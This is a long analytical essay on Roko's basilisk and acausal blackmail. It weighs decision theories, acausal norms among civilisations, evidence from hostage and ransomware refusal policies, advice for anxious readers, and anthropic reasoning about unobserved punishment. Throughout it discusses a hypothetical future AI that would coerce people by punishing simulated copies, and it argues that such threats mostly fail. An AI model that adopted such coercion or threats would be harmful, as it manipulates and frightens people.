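The objection is stronger when the aliens want different things. Suppose one punishes everyone who doesn't order chocolate ice cream, and another punishes everyone who doesn't order vanilla. The chances of meeting them are a and b, and nobody could meet both. Someone who orders neither flavor has a risk of a + b, and ordering chocolate would reduce this to b. But they might also meet, with probability d, an alien that punishes anyone who orders ice cream out of fear. Ordering chocolate then carries a risk of b + d, so it helps only if a is greater than d, the same comparison as before.

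The objection treats a and b as fixed, but they depend on whether the blackmailer has a motive to threaten. A blackmailer punishes people to influence what they do, and a threat can't influence someone who has no idea what it demands. Suppose compliance is worth 20 to the alien and punishing a refusal loses it 1, as in the basic blackmail game. A victim who knows nothing about the alien's wishes will happen to fulfil them half the time, whether or not the alien punishes people. The alien gets 10 on average if it makes no threat and 9.5 if it threatens and follows through. It therefore has no motive to threaten, so the ignorance that makes a and b equal also brings both close to zero.

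The poster suggested, for example, that the alien might demand that a victim flush a straw down the toilet at 3 a.m., which might help the alien through a long chain of effects. But the stranger the possible demands are, the less likely a victim is to guess the right one, and the less the alien can gain from a threat.

This answer requires the victim to be almost completely ignorant. If a threatened victim would try to obey and guess the demand correctly with probability q, the alien gets 20q − (1 − q) by threatening. That is more than 10 if q is above 11/21, or about 52%. A victim who does only slightly better than chance could therefore be worth threatening, provided they could tell a real threat from a bluff.

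The two defences of the basilisk therefore conflict. If people can tell what a future AI would want, complying might protect them, but then they can't also argue that they'll be punished whatever they do because the demands are unknowable. If they can't tell, blackmailers gain nothing by threatening them.

Like the argument about bluffing, this answer doesn't apply to beings that punish people for reasons other than influencing them. *[Stub] Extortion and Pascal's wager* notes that people usually present Pascal's hell as a fact about the universe. It suggests treating hell as extortion instead, by responding to a god who offers heaven and ignoring one who threatens hell. That advice makes sense only if the god's threat depends on how people respond.

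### Norms among distant civilisations

Critch offers a more hopeful reason to discount blackmailers. In Critch's view, a civilisation reasoning about others it cannot contact would do better to start by asking what most of them would approve of than what one of them might demand, since many could then reward it at the same time. It could also help decide what the whole group tolerates, for instance by refusing certain kinds of trade.

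Civilisations could arrive at shared norms by the sort of reasoning that Payor's lemma describes. Each supports a proposed norm if it concludes that others who considered the norm in the same way would support it too. Critch thinks moral philosophers have long been doing something roughly similar.

A norm is easier to agree on if everyone is likely to think of it. Critch therefore expects norms about respecting boundaries to be common, since boundaries such as cell membranes, skin, fences and national borders exist whatever anyone thinks of them. Respecting a boundary means getting the consent of whoever is on the other side before crossing it. A rule against entering someone's home without permission is therefore easier to agree on than a rule to follow this season's fashions. On a larger scale, a civilisation should get some form of consent before sending copies of itself into another's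 territory. Acausal blackmail would presumably break such norms, because it intrudes on people's decisions without their consent.

People often treat one another badly, and Critch strongly suspects that AIs would not automatically discover and obey the norms either. Dai asks why civilisations would settle on norms at all when they could combine their goals into a single set and pursue that. Critch answers that they would still have to decide how much weight each side gets and how to stop any side from exaggerating its wishes, and that both are questions about boundaries. Dai also suspects that most participants might be AIs that other civilisations created by accident and whose preferences are hard to guess.

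Bostrom (2024) makes the related proposal in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that norms based on the preferences or agreements of a "cosmic host" may well exist, and that people may have both moral and prudential reasons to build a superintelligence that follows them. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that the idea depends on poorly supported assumptions about what superintelligences and aliens want and whether they would think alike. Critch's argument needs similar assumptions, because a norm can't emerge from shared reasoning unless the participants reason in similar ways.

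### Whether the norms would protect humans

Even if such norms exist, they might protect only the minds that can take part in making them. Horosphere defines an acausal norm as a rule that many members of a group can see would benefit every member if most followed it. The relevant group might consist of minds that are fluent in reasoning about one another at a distance, which humans aren't, so the norms might leave humans out. People similarly accept that animals can suffer but exclude them from the bargaining because animals can't argue their case. A commenter on Critch's post raises a related worry, that other civilisations would gain little from treating humans well because humans have little to offer them.

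Horosphere considers two reasons the norms might cover humans anyway, though neither guarantees this. A norm against harming anyone is simpler than one with an exception for less capable minds, and so might be more widespread. But simplicity alone doesn't make a norm widespread. A powerful AI might also treat weaker beings well because it worries that still more powerful minds would exclude it in turn. Horosphere replies that the AI might be justifiably confident that no such minds exist.

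The comparison with animals supports the basilisk argument less, though. People harm animals for food and other purposes, but they don't try to influence a cow by committing to punish it for disobeying a demand it has to deduce. The cow couldn't work out that there was a threat. If humans are similarly bad at reasoning about distant minds, the norms may not protect them, but they are also poor targets for acausal blackmail.

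Horosphere answers Yudkowsky by arguing that a person needs only a simple understanding of another mind to be open to acausal extortion, and that acausal norms also require only a simple understanding. This somewhat weakens Horosphere's own position, because if a simple understanding is enough for the norms, it is unclear why they would exclude humans. Horosphere could reply that being threatened takes less skill than bargaining, as a child can understand a threat long before they can negotiate a contract. Humans would then be in danger only if they knew enough about the blackmailer to recognise a real threat, but too little for the norms to include them.

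## Whether people can precommit, and what refusal policies have achieved

Under the thesis, people are at fault for not having precommitted, which assumes that they could have. A program can do this easily. Before applying its usual decision theory, it can check a stored list of commitments for its situation and follow any entry it finds. A person can write the same list, but nothing forces them to follow it when the situation arises.

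### Vows and weak wills

One defender of the basilisk argued on LessWrong that someone could escape it by committing to refuse before working out what the AI had committed to, but that a human probably can't make that commitment binding on their later self, who has done the analysis. In another discussion, a commenter pointed out that people keep commitments all the time. The commenter acknowledged that people sometimes fail to keep them, but said people also sometimes fail to follow any decision theory, and nobody concludes that decision theory doesn't apply to them.

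The second argument is better, because in the basic blackmail game a person only has to be a little over 95% likely to refuse, and things other than a vow, such as laziness, could make them so. Someone holding a blackmail letter is tempted to pay because paying ends the matter. Complying with Roko's basilisk, however, would mean giving away one's disposable income or changing careers, and keeping it up for years, while refusing means carrying on as usual. The weakness of will that makes vows hard to keep therefore mostly makes refusing easier.

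Suppose, for illustration, that someone who hears of the basilisk has a 10% chance of following the argument to its end, a 20% chance of then accepting it, and a 20% chance of acting on it for long enough to be of any use. The chance that they comply is then 0.4%, less than a tenth of what the blackmailer needs in the basic game. The basilisk's defender granted something similar, saying that human fallibility can work as a precommitment, since a person who can't or won't think the argument through never gives in.

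This protects frightened people less. They may already have followed the argument to its end, and complying might relieve their fear. If half of them accepted the argument and a fifth of those acted on it, the chance of compliance would be 10%, which is above the threshold, though that chance still depends on what they later do.

A person can understand a decision theory in great detail without making decisions according to it. Learning about UDT therefore doesn't by itself turn the reader into the kind of agent that acausal threats can influence. Agreeing with Yudkowsky and Soares that one should refuse also doesn't guarantee that one will, and an accurate blackmailer would predict what people do rather than which theory they find convincing.

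### Committing late

Whether it can be too late to commit, as Horosphere fears, depends on what evidence the blackmailer uses. If a future AI decides whom to punish by reading old records, those records would already cover a person's whole life. They would include a resolution the person makes tomorrow, so no deadline has passed. Even a follower of CDT can accept this, since the resolution could causally influence what the AI reads.

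Deciding late to refuse could matter if the blackmailer stopped gathering evidence before the person decided. Suppose a frightened person is 30% likely to comply, and that this falls to 3% if they think it over and decide against complying. A blackmailer who knows their final state of mind puts p at 3% and, with the payoffs of the basic game, leaves them alone. A blackmailer who has only the earlier evidence must guess whether they will decide against complying. If half of such people do, the blackmailer puts p at 16.5%, and a threat looks worthwhile. An early vow might have prevented the threat. But the blackmailer would still have no reason to follow through unless the person could tell a real threat from a bluff.

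Someone who has worried for a year and done nothing for the blackmailer has already refused for a year. That is probably better evidence of what they will do next year than how firmly they promise, so a late commitment doesn't have to feel like a solemn vow.

### Reputation in place of prediction

Blackmailers who live in the same world as their victims can find out what the victims did last time, so they don't need to simulate them. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that giving in to a demand for $10,000 may cost much more than $10,000, since it encourages others to make demands. A potential victim can publicly announce that she will never give in. Giving in would then damage her credibility, which gives her a further reason to refuse. A threatener can build credibility too, for instance by carrying out part of a threat, but this doesn't work if the threat can take effect only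 long after the conflict is over.

The essay's example of a public refusal is the United States' policy of making no concessions to terrorists who take hostages. The policy dates from March 1973, when members of the Palestinian group Black September seized diplomats in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Nixon told a press conference that the United States would not give in to blackmail. Hours later, the hostage-takers killed two Americans and a Belgian. In a review for RAND, *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, Jenkins (2018) describes how Nixon's answer to a specific question became general policy. Officials at first mostly wanted to stop other governments from leaving the negotiating to Washington, but deterrence later became the main justification.

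### Whether paying ransoms leads to more kidnappings

The strongest evidence for refusing comes from Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*. They studied politically motivated kidnappings from 1978 to 2013, using a statistical model to estimate how often kidnappings occurred and when the rate changed. They compared the United States and Britain with the rest of the European Union and with a group of mostly European countries known for making concessions. The table, from figures Jenkins reports, shows how often kidnappers obtained a concession.

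| Nationality of hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Rest of the European Union | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Countries known for conceding | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Brandt and colleagues found that kidnappers' negotiating successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more over the whole study period. Sandler summed up the finding in a university news release, *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (Horner, 2016), saying that a government that gives in to free one hostage can expect roughly one more kidnapping.

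Even the governments that officially refuse are much less consistent than the hypnotised mayor, since kidnappers of their citizens still obtained concessions in about one case in ten, though some of those may have come from other governments. If kidnappers cared only about concessions, a 10.7% chance would make a kidnapping worthwhile when a concession was worth more than 8.3 times what they lost by failing. At 23.8%, it would only have to be worth more than 3.2 times as much. A partial refusal policy should therefore deter some kidnappers but not all, which fits what Brandt and colleagues found. They also warned that refusing does not protect a country from kidnapping. According to Horner, the United States had 84 victims after 2001, more than any other country, and Sandler thought it would have had many more if it had paid.

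Other researchers have found no such effect. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) covers at least 1,185 Western hostages of terrorist, militant and pirate groups since 2001. It counts 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons, and finds no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens are kidnapped. A 2015 study by Loertscher and Milton at West Point, which Jenkins reviews, likewise found little sign that jihadist groups chose victims by nationality, and found that they often seized whoever they could reach.

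These results don't refute Brandt and colleagues. Many Americans live and travel abroad, so a raw count could be high even if the policy greatly reduced each traveller's risk. Brandt and colleagues compared changes over time, which partly avoids this problem, but government policy wasn't the only thing that changed after 2001. Jenkins notes, for example, that al-Qaeda's kidnappers were active in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier targets than Americans or Britons. No government chose its policy at random, and the numbers are small. One database that Jenkins uses lists 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016, or about eight a year.

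The evidence on what happens to hostages is clearer. New America found that jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from European Union countries other than Britain, but only 33% of British hostages and 25% of American ones. The kidnappers' hostility to the United States may explain part of the gap, though New America also blames the refusal to make concessions. The victim in the blackmail game faced the same problem, because a refusal policy helped only if it prevented the threat.

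In RAND's case studies from the 1970s, the same policy had different results in different countries. Brazil freed 15 prisoners for the American ambassador in 1969. Kidnappers then took more diplomats and raised their demands, and Brazil freed 70 prisoners for the Swiss ambassador. Uruguay refused to negotiate, but kidnappings continued, often for publicity. When Argentina's government took a hard line, guerrillas targeted companies instead, and their ransom demands grew from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. By the mid-1970s, kidnappings had fallen in all three countries. Jenkins attributes this mainly to the governments suppressing the groups responsible, often brutally, rather than to their policies on concessions.

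Jenkins concludes, with some hesitation, that the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusing deters it. Kidnappers may not have heard of a refusal policy, may not believe it, or may not care because they want publicity or a human shield. The Reagan administration gave them reason to doubt such a policy in the 1980s, when it secretly sold arms to Iran in the hope of freeing hostages in Lebanon.

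### How governments break their own rule

Governments struggle to keep this commitment, even with lawyers, written policies and reputations to protect. *Popular Support for the No-Concessions Policy in Terrorist Hostage Takings* (Mertes, Böhm and Hüffmeier, 2024) reports that the G8 countries pledged in 2013 not to pay ransoms to terrorists, and that Germany, France and Italy paid millions soon afterwards. It also counts the 2014 exchange of five Taliban prisoners for an American soldier, Bowe Bergdahl, as a breach. Jenkins treats that exchange as an ordinary exchange of prisoners, which the policy never covered, though kidnappers may not see the difference.

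Public opinion may be part of the reason. Mertes and colleagues asked 301 Americans whether the government should never concede to terrorist demands, and the average answer was 4.96 on a scale from 1 (fully disagree) to 7 (fully agree). In later studies, people were more willing to support concessions after being told about the benefits. The participants weren't deciding a real case, but their answers suggest why a rule that seems right in calm times loses support once there is a hostage to save. Individuals who are tempted to break a refusal policy face the same dynamic inconsistency.

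### Taking the choice away

A law against paying can do some of what the hypnotist does. An official can tell the blackmailer that paying would be a crime, and the blackmailer can look up the law. However, Italy and Colombia both outlawed ransom payments for a time, with little apparent effect, according to Jenkins. Nigeria's government tried and failed to criminalise them in 2022, and ISS Africa reports that families there increasingly crowdfund ransoms on social media. Families have strong reasons to evade such a law, and few prosecutors would want to punish them for it.

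Ransom payments can also fund later attacks, which is a reason to refuse even if refusing deters nobody. Insight Threat Intelligence's *How Much Bang for the Buck?* summarises a 2025 study of West Africa by Lohse and Nyga, who found that ransom payments led to more terrorism in some cases.

Bans may work better against ransomware, in which attackers lock an organisation's computer files and demand payment to restore them. Hospitals and councils are audited, so they can't pay as quietly as a family can. North Carolina has banned its whole public sector from paying, while Florida's ban exempts educational institutions, according to StateScoop. Exempting schools may spare pupils some harm, but attackers who know the law might move on to whoever is still allowed to pay, as Argentina's guerrillas did.

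North Carolina's House of Representatives unanimously passed its ban on government ransomware payments, according to Government Technology. Specialists on the Ransomware Task Force, which had White House backing, wanted to discourage payments but couldn't agree on whether to prohibit them. In The Record's *An inside look into states' efforts to ban gov't ransomware payments*, a North Carolina official says the law discourages attackers from seeking money from public bodies. This matches the blackmail game's prediction, but the official's belief doesn't establish whether attacks fell after the ban.

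Britain may eventually provide better evidence. On 3 December 2026 its government said it would ban hospitals, schools, councils and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms. *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (Cabinet Office, 2026) presents the ban as the first of its kind. Parliament still has to pass the law. Medium and large organisations will have to report attacks within 72 hours and again after 28 days (Martin, 2026, *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*). The security minister said the government still lacked a comprehensive picture of ransomware attacks. Without a reliable count from before the ban, it will be hard to tell how many attacks the ban prevents.

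### Why this evidence doesn't test acausal dependence

In all these cases, a refusal policy influences blackmailers by causing them to expect no payment, either because they read about the policy or because they remember who paid last time. Followers of CDT, EDT and FDT can therefore agree that a believable public refusal should deter some threats, so the studies can't show which theory is right. The kidnappers also state their demands, which an acausal blackmailer never does.

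To test for acausal dependence, researchers would need cases in which the victim decided only after the blackmailer had made a prediction, and the decision could not have influenced that prediction. They would then check whether the predictions matched the decisions. No kidnapping database records this information. Even a close match would show only a correlation, and decision theories differ on whether an agent should act on such a correlation.

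The ransom studies offer some support for the simpler idea behind the blackmail game, that people who are known to pay attract more threats. They don't support the claim that privately failing to make a vow attracts a blackmailer who cannot observe that failure.

### Fear among people who take the thesis seriously

The idea of acausal blackmail has distressed some people. Roko's original post mentioned one person who had worried about it so much that they had terrible nightmares. In 2023, a LessWrong moderator wrote that a new user worried about the basilisk or something similar turned up about once a month. That estimate includes only people worried enough to post, so it gives little indication of how many others worry in private or read about the idea without being troubled.

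According to the moderator, a new user typically posts about their fears, other members explain why acausal extortion doesn't work on humans, and the user comes back with a special case that nobody has dealt with. No explanation seems to satisfy them for long, because they can always suspect that they have misunderstood it. The moderator thinks that for many of these people, worrying about the subject leads to more worrying. One reader, who had been thinking about acausal extortion for about ten months, replied that this had happened to them. Critch's essay on acausal norms, which the moderator recommends partly as reassurance, had made the subject a little more frightening for them.

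Trying to make a perfect vow to refuse could easily keep someone thinking about the threat, since they would have to return to it whenever they checked that the vow still held. People can be very unlikely to comply even if they never think about blackmailers.

The moderator's main advice is to stop trying to settle the question and find something else interesting to think about. Vladimir Nesov, a longtime LessWrong user, doubted in the comments that anxious readers would accept this, because they would resent being told to move on without an argument about the danger itself. This criticism is fair, but a person can look at the arguments once and still decide not to keep reopening the question.

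The rest of the advice is to get enough sleep, eat decent food, exercise (starting with a ten-minute walk if that is all someone can manage) and spend time with friends, preferably in person. The moderator also expects that seeing a therapist would help, and suggests that anyone with persistent, intrusive thoughts about the subject ask a psychiatrist about anxiety or depression. They guess offhand that one of these conditions contributes to more than 30% of cases that last over a month. They call all of this advice first guesses, because they had not yet seen anyone who was very worried stop worrying. They do know roughly a hundred people who take acausal trade seriously without fearing extortion, and who spend their time on jobs, hiking and music.

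## What the absence of observed punishment shows

Most people have never committed to any policy on acausal blackmail, and nobody knows of a case of a distant blackmailer punishing one of them. Whether this is reassuring depends on what people would expect to see if such blackmailers existed.

### Telling a punishment from a misfortune

The AI in *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* punishes simulations that it makes later, so the people who defied it would notice nothing. The simulating alien also punishes copies, so its victim's life on Earth would go on undisturbed.

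Someone might still fear that an illness or a lost job was a punishment. If it was, such misfortunes should happen more often to people who refused than to similar people who complied or never heard of the idea, and a single misfortune can't reveal a difference like that. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to the existence of punishers, that 20% of people have a serious misfortune in any year, and that punishers would raise this to 25% for refusers. One misfortune should then raise the 1% to about 1.25%, while a year without one should lower it to about 0.94%. (All the probabilities in these calculations are illustrations, not estimates.)

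A blackmailer who lives among its victims has a reason to make punishments recognisable, because each one frightens the next victim, but a distant blackmailer has no such reason.

### An ordinary life as evidence

How far an observation should change a belief depends on how likely the observation would be if the belief were true and if it were false. Bayes' rule puts this as a formula. Let H be the hypothesis that there are punishers who target people in one's own position, and let O be the observation of an ordinary life so far. Then

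P(H | O) = P(H) × P(O | H) / [P(H) × P(O | H) + P(not H) × P(O | not H)]

P(H) is the prior, meaning the probability before taking the observation into account. Let it be 1%, and let an ordinary life be certain if there are no punishers. (Real lives contain misfortunes, but the ones that would have happened anyway make no difference to the comparison.)

If punishers would already be punishing 90% of people in one's position, P(O | H) is 10%. The formula gives 0.001/0.991, so observing an ordinary life lowers the probability of H from 1% to about 0.1%. If punishers act only later, for instance after everyone now alive has died, P(O | H) is 100%. The formula then gives 0.01/1, so the probability of H stays at 1%.

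Someone unsure whether to fear immediate or delayed punishment can split the 1% evenly, giving 0.5% to each. After an ordinary life without observed punishment, the total falls to about 0.55%, nearly all of it for delayed punishment. The chance of delayed punishment rises only from 0.5% to 0.502%, because most of the probability lost by immediate punishment goes to there being no punishers. So a person who first feared immediate punishment can't justify moving all of that fear to a later date after each year without punishment.

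Punishment spread over a lifetime falls in between. If punishers would punish 90% of people at a steady rate over fifty years, ten years without punishment lower the 1% probability to 0.82%.

### Copies who live ordinary lives first

The calculation gets harder if punishers make copies of people. In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, Greene (2018) imagines a computer scientist, Margaret, who is writing a program to simulate millions of versions of her own past. The program shuts down any simulated Margaret who decides to run simulations herself and lets the others live out a natural lifespan. Until she makes that decision, Margaret cannot tell from her experience whether she is the original. Greene is concerned with the danger of creating such simulations, not with blackmail, but a blackmailer's copies could also live ordinary lives until they refuse.

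Suppose punishers, if they exist, make nine copies of every person. Someone living an ordinary life might then be the original or any of the copies. Philosophers call this a self-location problem, because the person may know everything about the world except which individual in it they are.

If the punishers certainly existed, the natural answer would be a 90% chance of being a copy. Elga defends this kind of answer in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, using a story about a threat. Dr. Evil, safe in a moon base, receives a message from people who never lie. They have made a duplicate of him, who is reading the same message in a replica of the base, and they will harm the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should consider himself equally likely to be the duplicate or the original, and so should surrender.

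Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that indifference principles usually confuse uncertainty with risk. A person who knows that a coin is fair knows that the chances are equal, but a person who has no idea which of two people they are does not.

Even if Elga is right, his principle covers only people in the same possible world. He calls it absurd to extend it to different possible worlds, since everyone would then have to think it as likely as not that they were a brain in a vat. Dr. Evil knows that his duplicate exists, but a person who has only imagined a punisher with nine copies of them doesn't know that any copies exist. Elga's principle therefore gives that person no reason to believe that they are probably a copy.

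They still need to know whether their own existence is evidence that there are punishers, and here the two best-known rules disagree. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, states both:

- Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), people keep the ordinary probabilities for how the world might be. Within each possible world, they reason as if someone had picked them at random from the observers who exist there and belong to their reference class, the group they count themselves as a member of.
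- Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), people reason as if someone had picked them at random from all the observers who might exist, given what they know.

The usual example is Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters put her to sleep and toss a fair coin. After heads, they wake her once, on Monday. After tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, SSA gives heads a probability of 1/2, because she always knew she would wake. SIA gives heads 1/3, because only one of the three possible wakings follows heads.

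SIA multiplies the 1% prior for the punishers with nine copies by ten, because ten people would be living this life instead of one. The chance that these punishers exist becomes 0.1/(0.1 + 0.99), or about 9%, while SSA leaves it at 1%.

| | Punishers exist | One is a copy |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1% | 0.9% |
| SIA | 9.2% | 8.3% |

### Problems with both rules

The SSA figure depends on the reference class. As Joe Carlsmith explains in *SIA > SSA, part 1*, SSA favours worlds in which people in one's own situation make up a larger share of that class. Suppose punishers copy only people who have thought about acausal blackmail, and 10 in every 1,000 people have. With nine copies of each, they become 100 in 1,090. If the reference class contains everyone, SSA raises the 1% to about 8.5%. If it contains only people who have thought about acausal blackmail, they make up the whole class whether or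 not punishers exist, and the 1% stays the same.

Even the calculation for immediate punishment depends on the choice of reference class. If the class includes only people whose lives are still ordinary, it excludes those already punished, and under SSA the chance of punishers stays at 1% instead of falling to 0.1%. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) describes the same difficulty with the absence of visible aliens. Even if alien expansion had filled 99.9% of the universe, anyone able to ask about it might have to be in the remainder, and under SSA the absence of visible aliens would then be little evidence against such an expansion. Under SIA it would be some evidence, because SIA favours worlds with more people in the questioner's position. For the same reason, the chance of immediate punishers under SIA is 0.1% whatever the reference class.

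In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) argue that the choice of reference class does not affect substantive conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question. Their rule multiplies the probability that a person with exactly one's own memories exists by the probability of being that person rather than someone else in the class. The answer then depends on proportions, not total numbers. If punishers copy everyone equally, the proportions don't change and the chance that punishers exist stays at 1%. If they copy only people who have thought about blackmail, that chance is 8.5% with a large class.

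Brewer and colleagues developed their rule from an earlier one by Radford Neal, which depends only on the probability that someone with one's exact memories exists somewhere. Under Neal's rule, perfect copies make no difference because they exist only if the original does, but minds that are merely similar do, because each is another chance for those exact memories to occur. Neal's rule would therefore raise the probability of Horosphere's AI, which might simulate roughly average people, but not that of the alien with its perfect copies.

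The main objection to SIA is Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists are about to test two theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. The philosopher tells them the test is unnecessary, because the theory with more observers is already about a trillion times more likely. Carlsmith agrees that this is a bad result but accepts it, because he thinks the objections to SSA are worse.

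SIA can make almost any punisher look probable if the story includes enough copies. With a prior of one in a million and a trillion copies of each person, the odds become about a million to one in favor of the punishers existing. But SIA boosts harmless simulators in the same way. If simulators who never punish anyone have ten times the prior of punishers and make as many copies, the chance of punishers can't rise above 1 in 11, however many copies there are. The chance then depends on how common punishers are among simulators, and an ordinary life is no evidence about that.

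### Threats that nobody sees carried out

A blackmailer who predicts perfectly and threatens only people who will give in never has to punish anyone. If such blackmailers exist, we should therefore expect to see no punishments.

| | Blackmailer with perfect predictions | No blackmailer |
|---|---|---|
| Refuser | no threat, no punishment | no threat, no punishment |
| Payer, ordinary blackmail | a letter, no punishment | no letter, no punishment |
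| Payer, acausal blackmail | no letter, no punishment | no letter, no punishment |

Only someone who would pay in ordinary blackmail can learn anything from receiving no threat, because a blackmailer would have sent them one. Someone whose refusal deters blackmail has the same experiences as someone in a world without blackmailers. So does someone who complies with acausal blackmail, except that they have also given something up.

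If its predictions are imperfect, a blackmailer will occasionally threaten and punish someone it wrongly expected to pay. If it makes this mistake with 1% of refusers, a refuser who initially saw a 1% chance that blackmailers exist should lower that estimate only to 0.99% after not being punished. More accurate predictions make the absence of punishment weaker evidence against blackmailers. But they also make punishment rarer, so this doesn't support the claim that suffering is likely.

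Economists have studied how beliefs about unseen punishments survive. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* explains that people can't learn the consequences of things they never do. In a self-confirming equilibrium, everyone's beliefs are correct about what they see happen, but may be wrong about what would happen if they acted differently.

In *Superstition and Rational Learning*, Fudenberg and Levine (2006) ask which false beliefs last when people are rational and patient enough to experiment. They compare two ways of deterring crime. In one, people grow up believing that lightning strikes criminals. Young people commit a few crimes to test the belief, discover that lightning strikes the innocent just as often, and stop believing it.

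The other comes from the Code of Hammurabi. An accused person had to leap into the river. If they drowned, the accuser got their house, and if they survived, the accuser was put to death. This deters false accusations as long as people believe that the river drowns the guilty and spares the innocent. An accuser can test that belief only by making a false accusation, and can do that only after a crime. The system makes crime rare, so accusers seldom get the chance, and anything they learned would be of little use for years. *Superstition and Rational Learning* concludes that even patient, rational accusers won't experiment, so the false belief survives.

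Nearly everyone who hears of Roko's basilisk goes on living as before, and nothing happens to them. This is evidence against the belief that acausal punishment is immediate. The belief that punishment comes after death can survive, because people would never see the result while alive.

People who trust in refusal have the same problem. Someone who has always refused and never been threatened can't tell whether refusing deterred blackmailers or there were none. Researchers can compare governments that pay ransoms with governments that refuse, but nobody can make such a comparison for distant blackmailers.

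### Agents that update and agents that do not

An agent that updates revises its probabilities after an ordinary life and then chooses what to do, while an updateless agent uses its original probabilities to choose a policy.

Whether an agent updates on having an ordinary life often makes no practical difference. Suppose the punishers who reach 90% of refusers at once will later return for the rest unless those people start to comply. Complying means a loss of 20 and punishment a loss of 50, as in the basic blackmail game. An updating agent with an ordinary life puts the chance of punishers at about 0.1%, so it expects to lose about 0.05 by refusing and 20 by complying. An updateless agent weights each loss by the original probability that life turns out ordinary and the loss follows, which gives 0.05 for refusing and 19.8 for complying. These are the updating agent's expected losses multiplied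 by 0.991, the original probability of an ordinary life, so both agents refuse.

They can differ when a blackmailer's behaviour depends on what the agent would do in an ordinary life. Suppose the blackmailer predicts perfectly, makes nine copies of anyone it expects to comply, and makes none of anyone it expects to refuse. Complying loses 500 and being punished loses 1,000,000. An agent that follows CDT and SIA, and expects to comply, calculates an 8.3% chance that it is a copy. Refusing would then lose about 83,000 on average, so it complies. If it expected to refuse, it would conclude that there were no copies and that complying would waste 500, so it would refuse. Each expectation confirms itself, so someone frightened into expecting to comply will find that complying looks rational.

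Similarly, Greene argues that if Margaret decides against running simulations for reasons the original Margaret would share, her decision is good evidence that nobody is simulating her.

An updateless agent compares the two policies. Complying loses at least 500 in every world, while refusing loses nothing because the blackmailer then never makes the copies. The agent therefore refuses, even if its life so far is exactly what a copy's would be. If the blackmailer instead copied everyone and punished every copy that refused, complying would be the better policy at these stakes, unless someone who punished copies for complying were about as likely to exist.

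Under Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, a version of UDT for problems with copies, an agent doesn't need to choose between SSA and SIA. Its decisions depend instead on how much it cares about its copies. Suppose that Sleeping Beauty, each time she wakes, can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. If she adds up the gains from all her wakings, she should pay up to 67 cents, because after tails she wins twice. If she averages the gains over her wakings, she should pay only up to 50 cents. These are the prices she would reach using SIA and SSA respectively, but she can work them out without deciding how likely tails is. Whether nine punished copies should count nine times as much as one is likewise partly a question about what a person values, and no observation can settle it.

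### Missing traces and past suffering

A reply to the alien scenario on LessWrong argues that any being likely enough to worry about would have left evidence of itself, and that because we have found none, an uneventful universe is the most probable kind. This reasoning is sound if the being can act in our world. If a punisher had a 50% chance of leaving a recognisable sign by now, finding none would lower a 1% prior probability that it exists to about 0.5%.

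A blackmailer in another universe can't leave signs in ours, though. Another commenter points out that it can't leave them for the copies of people it simulates either. The original on Earth can't receive a sign, so a copy who received one would no longer match the original. Anyone who received a real sign would also know they were in a simulation, which would remove the uncertainty this kind of blackmail depends on. As in XOR blackmail, the signs people receive can change without the danger changing.

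The forum post *Our Reality* argues that we may live in a simulation run by an AI that wants only to make paperclips. It cites suffering as some evidence against simulators with human morals, since many people would think it wrong to create simulated beings who suffer, while an AI indifferent to suffering would have no objection. Even if this is right, it is not evidence for blackmail, because an indifferent simulator would have no interest in punishing people who refused to comply. We would also expect to see suffering if we were not in a simulation.

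In a discussion of Roko's post, one user described the opposite possibility of "rescue simulations", in which a friendly future AI reruns history with the disasters averted. The user asked whether having already suffered something terrible is evidence that nobody will ever build such an AI. SSA and SIA disagree about this too. Suppose the prior probability of such an AI is 10%, and that it would make nine rescued copies of each person who suffered. Under SSA, with all ten versions in the reference class, only one in ten would remember the disaster, so remembering it lowers the probability to about 1%. Under SIA the probability stays at 10%, because exactly one person remembers the disaster whether or not the AI exists. The puzzle is a good reason, as the user suggested, to distrust all such hopes and fears about superintelligences.

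*(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* includes the suggestion that even dismissing the basilisk could be evidence of being a simulation that will later be punished. It would be evidence only if simulated people dismissed the basilisk more often than others do. The argument gives no reason to think they would, and it even assumes that some simulated observers would be more inclined to accept the basilisk.

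### Which versions of the thesis lose support

The absence of observed punishment counts most heavily against the claim that people become targets merely by understanding acausal blackmail, if the punishment is supposed to come during their lives. The LessWrong moderator knows about a hundred people who take acausal trade seriously and live ordinary lives. If the claim were true and gave each of them an independent 5% chance of having been visibly punished by now, the chance that all hundred would have escaped is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Their escape would then cut a prior of 1% for the claim to about 0.006%. If punishers would instead punish either all hundred or none, the hundred cases provide no more evidence than one.

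The absence of observed punishment also counts against immediate punishment for disobedience, since few of the people who have heard of the basilisk have done what it supposedly wants. The claim about refusal is harder to test, because people can't see a distant blackmailer's threats, and only those who refused without having committed to refuse would be punished. Still, most people have made no commitment and carry on as usual, so if such punishments were both common and immediate, people should have noticed them. A blackmailer who predicted well enough would leave people who would refuse alone, so the absence of punishment is not evidence against that kind of blackmailer, but it would also pose no danger to them.

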